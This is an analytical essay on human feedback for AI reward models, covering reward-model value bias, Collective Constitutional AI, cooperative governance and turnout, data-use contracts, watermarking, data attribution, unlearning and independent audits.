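A standard reward model gives each response a single score, so if 52% of people prefer response A, the other 48% get the answer they like less. Kirk and colleagues found that even the most popular of their 21 models was American participants' first choice only 45% of the time when shown alongside up to three others. Better sampling can identify the most popular answer more reliably, but a developer would have to offer different answers to different people to satisfy most of them.

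Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, so it reflects that model's leanings as well as the contributors' choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical preference data. They had each reward model score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and success, while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and friendship.

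Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 preference comparisons to bring the Llama and Gemma versions close together, and the same number did not close the gap between either of them and a third model family, Qwen. On this evidence, if a developer ordered 50,000 comparisons, much of the original model's outlook could remain, no matter how representative the contributors were. However, the experiments used small models and general-purpose comparisons. Comparisons specifically about freedom or friendship might have changed the scores faster.

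In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared the opinions implied by seven openly available reward models with the answers of 60 groups in American opinion surveys. Some models were much closer to public opinion than others, but all seven tended to be closest to the same groups. The ranking of income groups by closeness was especially similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.91. The models came closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education.

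Elle also tried telling the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, which made almost no difference. A developer that buys unrepresentative judgements probably can't correct the result with such an instruction. But most of the data dates from 2024, so newer models may behave differently, and developers build reward models to score chatbot answers rather than survey options.

### Asking the public for principles

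Under Constitutional AI, an AI judge applies principles that can come from outside the developer's staff. In an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, Anthropic asked the public to supply them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but the company's tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

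Participants suggested rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's suggestions. Software sorted them into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. For each suggestion, the organisers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

Suppose 80% of voters belong to the first group. A rule with 95% support in the first group and 50% in the second would get 86% of all votes, while a rule with 85% support in each group would get 85%. The first rule would narrowly win a simple vote, but the second has a much higher group-aware consensus score, 0.72 compared with 0.48. The lowest-scoring suggestions that Huang and colleagues kept scored about 0.72.

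A cooperative could use the same formula to stop a large group of young members from outvoting a small group of older ones. The legal analysis *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the public process as promising but still a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this criticism because a rule needs strong support in both groups. But it gives no special protection to a minority too small or scattered to form a group, or to people who never joined the cooperative.

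The organisers also made several important decisions themselves. Participants submitted 1,127 suggestions, of which 275 remained after moderation. The organisers then merged similar ideas, rewrote them as instructions to a model, and set the cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. The two lists shared about half their concepts. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot easy for disabled people to use.

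Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias than the other in all nine social categories of a standard test and did about as well in mathematics and general knowledge. Its answers were two or three percentage points less similar to every political group's opinions, probably because it declined more political questions.

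This does not establish that the model followed the public's rules, and Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether it did. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far models trained this way follow each of their principles. Still, developers may like a method that needs only about a thousand people and a single consultation.

### When a community cooperative beats a panel

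The three arrangements miss different people.

| | Community cooperative | Paid representative panel | Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | People who choose to join | Paid volunteers whom the company selects to match a census | 1,002 Americans from a survey company |
| What they supply | Comparisons, and missing responses if the contract allows | Comparisons or ratings | Principles for a model to apply |
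| Who is most likely to be missing | People with little interest in joining | Small communities, and countries where the company has few participants | People unfamiliar with AI |
| How long they take part | As long as they remain members | Usually one short task | One consultation |

A panel is usually better than a cooperative for judging what a whole country wants. The company can set quotas before anyone starts, so that 600 of 1,000 participants are over 35. This avoids the precision lost by weighting the answers of 200 older members to count as 600. A cooperative could set similar quotas for each order, but it would have to turn away many of its younger members, who are also its owners.

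A cooperative has an advantage over a representative panel when the developer needs the views of a small community. Suppose 0.5% of a country's people speak a particular language. A representative panel of 1,000 would include about five of them, and an estimate of speakers' preferences based on those five would typically be off by about 22 percentage points. A cooperative with 300 speakers would reduce the error due to chance to about three points. Its estimate would be more accurate than the panel's unless its members' preferences differed from other speakers' by more than about 22 points.

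A panel company could avoid this problem by recruiting 300 speakers itself, if it could find them. Kirk and colleagues could get census-matched samples only for Britain and the United States, and all their participants spoke English. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) could not test their models with people in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few participants there. Te Hiku Media and Aya, by contrast, each found more than 2,000 contributors through people who already cared about the languages.

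Agarwal and colleagues offer developers another way to reach such countries without recruiting contributors. They took answers from an international values survey with nationally representative samples from 92 countries. AI models then turned those answers into realistic prompts with preferred and rejected responses. The first release covers 100 survey respondents in each of 20 countries and contains about 500,000 of these synthetic comparisons, none of which the respondents saw or judged.

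Training on this data moved models closer to the values of all five countries that Agarwal and colleagues tested. In blind comparisons with the original model, people in India and Japan chose the trained model's answers as more typical of their country about 70% of the time. The result in Brazil was not clearly better than chance. The trained models remained far more alike than the countries are, preserving only about 18% of the variation between countries. A different training method preserved 30%, so some of the loss came from the training method rather than the data.

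A community cooperative can supply information that a survey of values did not record. All the synthetic comparisons are in English, so they cannot teach a model which of two sentences sounds rude in Shona, one of Zimbabwe's main languages. Shona speakers could judge this, explain why, and write a better sentence if both were wrong. If the cooperative recruited only people who are comfortable online, its members might all speak like young people in Harare, so it would need to reach others too, perhaps by visiting villages or working with a local radio station.

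## Accountability to members and control over developers

A Shona speakers' cooperative that recruited well beyond Harare could still serve its managers, or the developer that pays it, rather than its members. Members need a way to replace managers who ignore them, and managers need a way to hold the developer to its promises. The developer is harder to control because it can keep benefiting from people's judgements after breaking the terms under which it bought them.

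### Do democratic organisations stay democratic?

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels argued that every democratic organisation eventually falls under the control of a small elite, which he called the "iron law of oligarchy". Full-time leaders gain knowledge that ordinary members lack, a large membership cannot meet often enough to make decisions, and many people are content to be led. Beatrice and Sidney Webb similarly predicted that worker-owned firms would either fail or become like ordinary companies. Economists and sociologists call this the degeneration thesis. Losing control to managers is a plausible worry for the 500 doctors in the medical order, who work seven hours each while their managers deal with the developer every day.

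A 2022 review of 77 studies found much less degeneration than Michels predicted. It covered 83 democratic enterprises, nine of them in Mondragon, a Basque network of cooperatives. Of the 74 outside Mondragon, 47 (63.5%) either showed no sign of degeneration (39) or had degenerated and recovered (eight). Seven had degenerated fully, including one whose managers bought out all the worker shareholders. The other 20 had partly degenerated, including Cooperative Home Care Associates, which grew from 12 workers, all of them owners, to about 2,300, about 70% of them owners.

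The review probably makes survival look easier than it is, because it left out firms whose democratic model had lasted less than five years, unless they had degenerated sooner. A firm that went bankrupt in its second year while still democratic would not appear. The review also left out traditional consumer cooperatives, in which customers vote and most employees do not. A feedback cooperative with thousands of occasional raters might resemble a consumer cooperative more than a firm whose members work together every day.

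### Who votes

*2024 Findings from the Cooperative Governance Research Initiative* (Berner and Liang, 2025) reports a survey of 436 American cooperatives. Average turnout was about 80% in worker cooperatives and about 10% in consumer cooperatives. Size may explain much of the gap, since the median worker cooperative had seven members and the median consumer cooperative had 8,900. Only 12% of the organisations contacted replied, and those with active members may have been more likely to reply. If 10% of the 500 doctors voted, a majority of 26 could choose the board.

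Turnout can be much lower in very large cooperatives. Co-op (2026), a British retailer owned by its customers, reports that just over 52,000 people voted at its 2025 annual meeting. It had 7.2 million active members by the end of that year, so fewer than 1% voted, although some had not spent enough to qualify. Co-op (2026) later announced that voting rose by more than 50% in 2026, which would bring turnout to about 1%. All 11 motions passed, but the three from the members' council were only advisory, according to the list of motions (Co-op, 2026).

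Turnout can be low even when members vote on giving up their cooperative's independence. Convenience Store reports that Southern Co-op's 300,000 members cast 16,091 votes when they approved its merger into the larger Co-op, a turnout of about 5%. Low turnout can mean that members are satisfied, but it can also be a form of free-riding.

Incumbents can use this apathy. ILSR, a research group that supports local ownership, found turnout below 10% in more than 70% of American electricity cooperatives, according to GEO, a publication about cooperatives. The data covered 2006 to 2011. ILSR also describes how one of these cooperatives collected hundreds of proxy votes from absent members and gave them to people at the meeting, who were expected to cast them for the incumbent. In Berner and Liang's survey, 55% of cooperatives with elected boards had not held a contested election in three years.

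Members of the American outdoor retailer REI rejected all of the board's candidates in 2025. The board had put forward three candidates for three seats and left out two whom the shop workers' union supported. The union asked members to withhold their votes and estimates that about 115,000 did so, Nonprofit Quarterly reports. According to Cascade PBS (2025), the bylaws require an unopposed candidate to receive at least as many votes for as withheld, so all three lost. Members could reject the candidates this way but could not choose replacements. Any member may apply to stand, according to REI (2025), but a committee of the board decides who reaches the ballot. Members elected three directors the following February, REI (2026) announced.

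A cooperative can give members more power by letting them nominate directors and propose resolutions directly. At Nationwide, a British building society, 250 members can nominate a director and 500 can put a resolution to a vote (*Our Annual General Meeting*). The doctors' cooperative might set both thresholds at 25 members.

Some protections work even when few people vote. The cooperative could publish the accounts of every order, so each doctor could see how it spent the developer's money. If running costs rose from $120,000 to $160,000 on the next order, she could complain or leave. But as the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970, the members who care most about quality may be the first to leave, and managers then face less criticism. In a trust, a beneficiary can ask a court to enforce the trustees' duties without winning an election, though she has to discover the breach and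 pay for a lawyer.

None of this helps much if the organisation depends on one customer. The cooperative's running costs were $120,000 over six weeks, or $20,000 a week. Even if it had saved its whole $47,000 surplus instead of paying it to members, it could cover those costs for just over two weeks after losing the developer. With so little in reserve, its managers would have good reason to give way in a dispute, whatever members had voted for. A single lender or donor can have the same influence. Some of the fully degenerated firms in the 2022 review relied on one bank, which affected their spending or their choice of staff. The cooperative could refuse to take more than half its income from one source, but a new cooperative may have only one customer.

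### What a contract could require

Vincent and colleagues suggest bargaining over price, future payment, limits on how developers use data, and reports on that use. A feedback supplier could also ask for credit, an audit, and publication of the labelling guidelines.

| Term | How a breach might come to light | What the supplier could get |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Training records, or an employee who reports it | Compensation; retraining if the contract provides for it |
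| No resale | A leaked copy with identifying marks | Compensation from the buyer, but usually little from a third party that bought in good faith |
| Report on what the model learned | The report is missing or disagrees with an auditor's tests | A court order to produce it, or money held back |
| Audit | The developer refuses access | A court order, or money held back |
| Published guidelines | Raters compare them with the instructions they followed | A court order to publish |
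| Credit | Anyone can read the model's documentation | A correction |
| Continuing payment | Records of training runs or sales | The unpaid sum with interest |

Requirements to publish guidelines and give credit are the easiest terms to enforce, because a breach is visible and the developer can correct it without changing the model. A developer may refuse to publish guidelines that would help competitors or people trying to get around its safety rules, but the two sides could agree to publish them after six months.

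Continuing payment is manageable if the formula is simple. The developer might pay another 50 cents per comparison, or $25,000 for the medical order, each time it trained a new model on the file. A share of the chatbot's revenue would be much harder to calculate, because the parties would have to agree how much of it came from the doctors' work. The repeat fees may not bring in much, since old comparisons lose their value as models change.

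Limits on use are hard to write. The doctors might forbid the developer to train a model that helps insurers reject claims, but if the developer trains a general-purpose chatbot on their comparisons, an insurer can use it for the same purpose. To prevent this, the contract would also have to restrict the developer's customers, and few developers would accept that in return for one order of 50,000 comparisons. Limits are more realistic for a specialised medical model with few, known customers.

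### Detecting a forbidden use

Suppose the cooperative licensed a developer to train one model on its doctors' written reasons, and suspects that the developer also used them to train another. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) tests one way to find out. Before releasing the text, its owner has a language model reword it so that its word choices follow a faint statistical pattern set by a secret key. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the pattern. The owner then scores the suspect model's predictions against the real key and 999 unused ones. If the model had never trained on the marked text, the real key would have a one in 1,000 chance of scoring highest.

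The test worked very well when the model had seen a lot of marked text, but did little better than guessing when such text made up about 0.05% of training, the lowest exposure. It also requires the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, which a developer may not reveal. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) proposes a test that needs only a model's ordinary output. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) compared the probability a model assigned to the released wording with the probabilities it assigned to private rewordings of the same text. This method detected four test sets that each appeared only once and made up less than 0.001% of the training text.

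A plain comparison has no wording to mark, because the doctor only chooses between two answers written by the developer's model. The doctors' reasons could be marked, but a machine would have to reword them, and a buyer that pays for human work may object to that. Marks are more useful against resale, because the cooperative could give each buyer a slightly different version of the reasons and trace a leaked file to the buyer it came from.

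For plain comparisons, the best evidence is probably the developer's records of where its training data came from. The contract could require a log of the datasets used in each training run, with every file identified by a fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. An auditor could then search the log for the cooperative's file. But changing a single label changes the fingerprint, and the log may not include every run, so the auditor would also need to check it against the developer's computing records and speak to staff.

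### Finding out what a model learned

The doctors might also want to know whether their judgements made the chatbot better at recognising a stroke. Data attribution addresses this question by estimating how particular training examples affected a model. One technique, the influence function, estimates how the model's errors on a chosen set of test questions would change if one training example counted slightly more. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a reward model trained on 15,000 comparisons. People checked 100 labels that the method had flagged as harmful in a public dataset and judged 47 to be wrong.

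Min and colleagues made the technique more practical by cutting the storage needed for each comparison from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. At that rate, 50,000 comparisons would need about 13 gigabytes instead of 8,000. But the results depend on who chooses the test questions. If the test favours short answers, a doctor who prefers thorough ones will appear to have harmed the model. The estimates also cover only the reward model, and the chatbot's later training may strengthen or cancel a label's effect. They are therefore better for finding doubtful labels than for deciding what the developer owes each doctor.

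A list of influence scores would mean little to most members, so a report should also put the lessons into words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses a set of preferences into written principles that people can inspect for bias. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) lets people correct what a model has inferred about them. For instance, after someone chooses a film, the model might state that she likes emotional stories, and she can confirm or change the statement. In experiments with about 450 people each, on films and moral dilemmas, these corrections could make predictions of people's later choices more accurate.

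A doctor could use this to explain that she chose an answer for its accuracy rather than its length. But when Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to chatbot responses, its 15 named qualities captured only about 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14% to 17% for films, wines and moral dilemmas. Such a report would leave out most of the ways two answers differ, so members could not assume that it included whatever had influenced the model.

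### Removing judgements from a model

Deleting the doctors' file does not undo what a model has learned from it. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The surest method is to retrain the model without that data. A developer can reduce the retraining needed by planning ahead. For example, it could train ten reward models on separate sets of 5,000 comparisons and average their scores. If one doctor's comparisons were all in the same set, removing them would require retraining only one of the ten. But the chatbot would already have learned from the old scores, so the developer would also have to repeat that stage of the chatbot's training.

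Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead, with much less computation, but they are hard to trust. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models that were supposed to have forgotten certain books and news articles. Some methods left 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, and this rose to 83% when the researchers stored the models' numbers less precisely, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. Later methods may do better. The influence of preferences is also harder to check than that of a book, because it may be only a slight tendency towards caution, which an auditor cannot detect by asking the model to recite text.

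Regulators sometimes require companies to delete whole models. The American law firm Mintz (2024) traces this remedy to the US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had collected Facebook users' data illegally. In its 2021 settlement with the photo company Everalbum, the commission set a 90-day deadline for deletion.

Getting a developer to delete data and the models trained on it can take years. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. The FTC alleged that OkCupid placed no contractual limits on the photos' use and later took extensive steps to conceal the transfer, which a newspaper exposed in 2019. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, Clarifai confirmed only in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them.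 Nobody paid a fine, and it is unknown whether models derived from Clarifai's still exist elsewhere.

A feedback cooperative with a written contract would be in a stronger position than OkCupid's users, but it should not expect a court to order the deletion of a leading chatbot. If the doctors supplied 50,000 of a million comparisons, deletion would also waste the other 950,000 and take the model away from its users. Money is a more realistic remedy. The developer could deposit $50,000, a tenth of the price, with an independent agent for a year, and an arbitrator could award it to the cooperative after a breach. The deposit would deter only breaches worth less than $50,000 to the developer. A larger agreed sum would deter more, but courts may refuse to enforce one that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

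The cooperative can also refuse the next order from a developer that breaks its promises. Comparisons go out of date, which keeps royalties low but also means the developer will soon need new ones. This gives a reliable supplier some leverage, though not much if Mercor can supply other doctors within a few weeks.

### When members and the public disagree

Even if the doctors control their managers and the developer keeps every promise, the people who use the chatbot still have no vote in the cooperative. Neither do people who never use it but whose lives it affects, such as a patient whose doctor relies on its advice.

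If AI judges became as good as the doctors on 45,000 of the 50,000 comparisons, the developer could buy the other 5,000 from the doctors for $50,000 and have a model judge the 45,000 for less than $450. It would save almost $450,000, which it could spend on checking the chatbot's answers in other languages. But the doctors' total pay would fall from $333,000 to $33,300, or from $667 to $67 each. A board that served its members faithfully would oppose the change. It might exaggerate the AI judges' mistakes, or campaign for a law requiring doctors to make every comparison.

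Users might not gain from the cut, since the developer could keep the money. The doctors might also be right about mistakes that the developer had missed. Sometimes the two groups want the same thing, as when Google's raters asked for more time to check long answers. Members may also care about more than their own benefit. REI's customers, for example, sided with its shop workers despite gaining nothing obvious for themselves. But the members' income depends on how much human labelling the chatbot is judged to need, so outsiders have little reason to trust the board's judgement on this.

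A developer could also present its contract with the doctors as proof that the public had approved its model. *Facing the ambiguities of participation in data-driven projects* (Fassbender, Kuehnlein and Henderson, 2025) reviews 27 projects and distinguishes those that shared the work with participants from those that shared the decisions. It discusses "participation-washing", using participation mainly to improve an organisation's image, and warns that shared roles can blur responsibility. If the chatbot gave dangerous advice, the developer might blame the doctors' ratings even though it had written the instructions.

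One remedy is to give users seats on the cooperative's board. Eroski, a Spanish retailer in the Mondragon network, gives its consumer members and worker members equal representation. A mixed board can settle a conflict before it reaches the developer, and users may notice problems that raters never see. But equal numbers can produce deadlock, and a minority of user directors could be outvoted whenever they disagreed with the raters' directors. Many employees of Eroski's subsidiaries are not members, so its board does not represent everyone its decisions affect.

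It also matters who chooses the users' directors. Only 16% of the cooperatives in Berner and Liang's survey allowed directors from outside the membership, and the existing board or the members usually selected these outside directors. If the doctors choose the users' directors, they can choose people who favour more paid labelling.

Public regulation covers people whom no cooperative represents. A government could require every developer to test medical chatbots to the same standard, whoever supplied the ratings, and voters can remove a government that sets the standard badly. Regulators can also demand documents that a small supplier could not get. But the OkCupid case took more than six years from the newspaper report to the settlement, and the commission could not impose a fine for that kind of violation. A rule that specified the number of human judgements could become outdated before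 it took effect, and the doctors' cooperative would probably lobby over it.

Independent audits are faster, and auditors can adapt them to each model. In the example, an auditor could draw 500 of the 50,000 comparisons at random and compare the doctors' choices with the AI judge's. At $10 a comparison, this would cost $5,000. If the choices differed on 10% of the sample, the margin of error would be under three percentage points. The auditor could then ask other doctors to examine the differences. The auditor could also inspect training logs and the cooperative's accounts without publishing trade secrets.

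Whoever pays the auditor can influence what it examines. A developer and a cooperative that share the bill may both prefer that the auditor not examine how users are affected. A regulator could reduce this risk by appointing the auditor, charging both sides and publishing the results. Users would then know how often the doctors' judgements made a difference, but the audit alone would not let them change what the developer bought.
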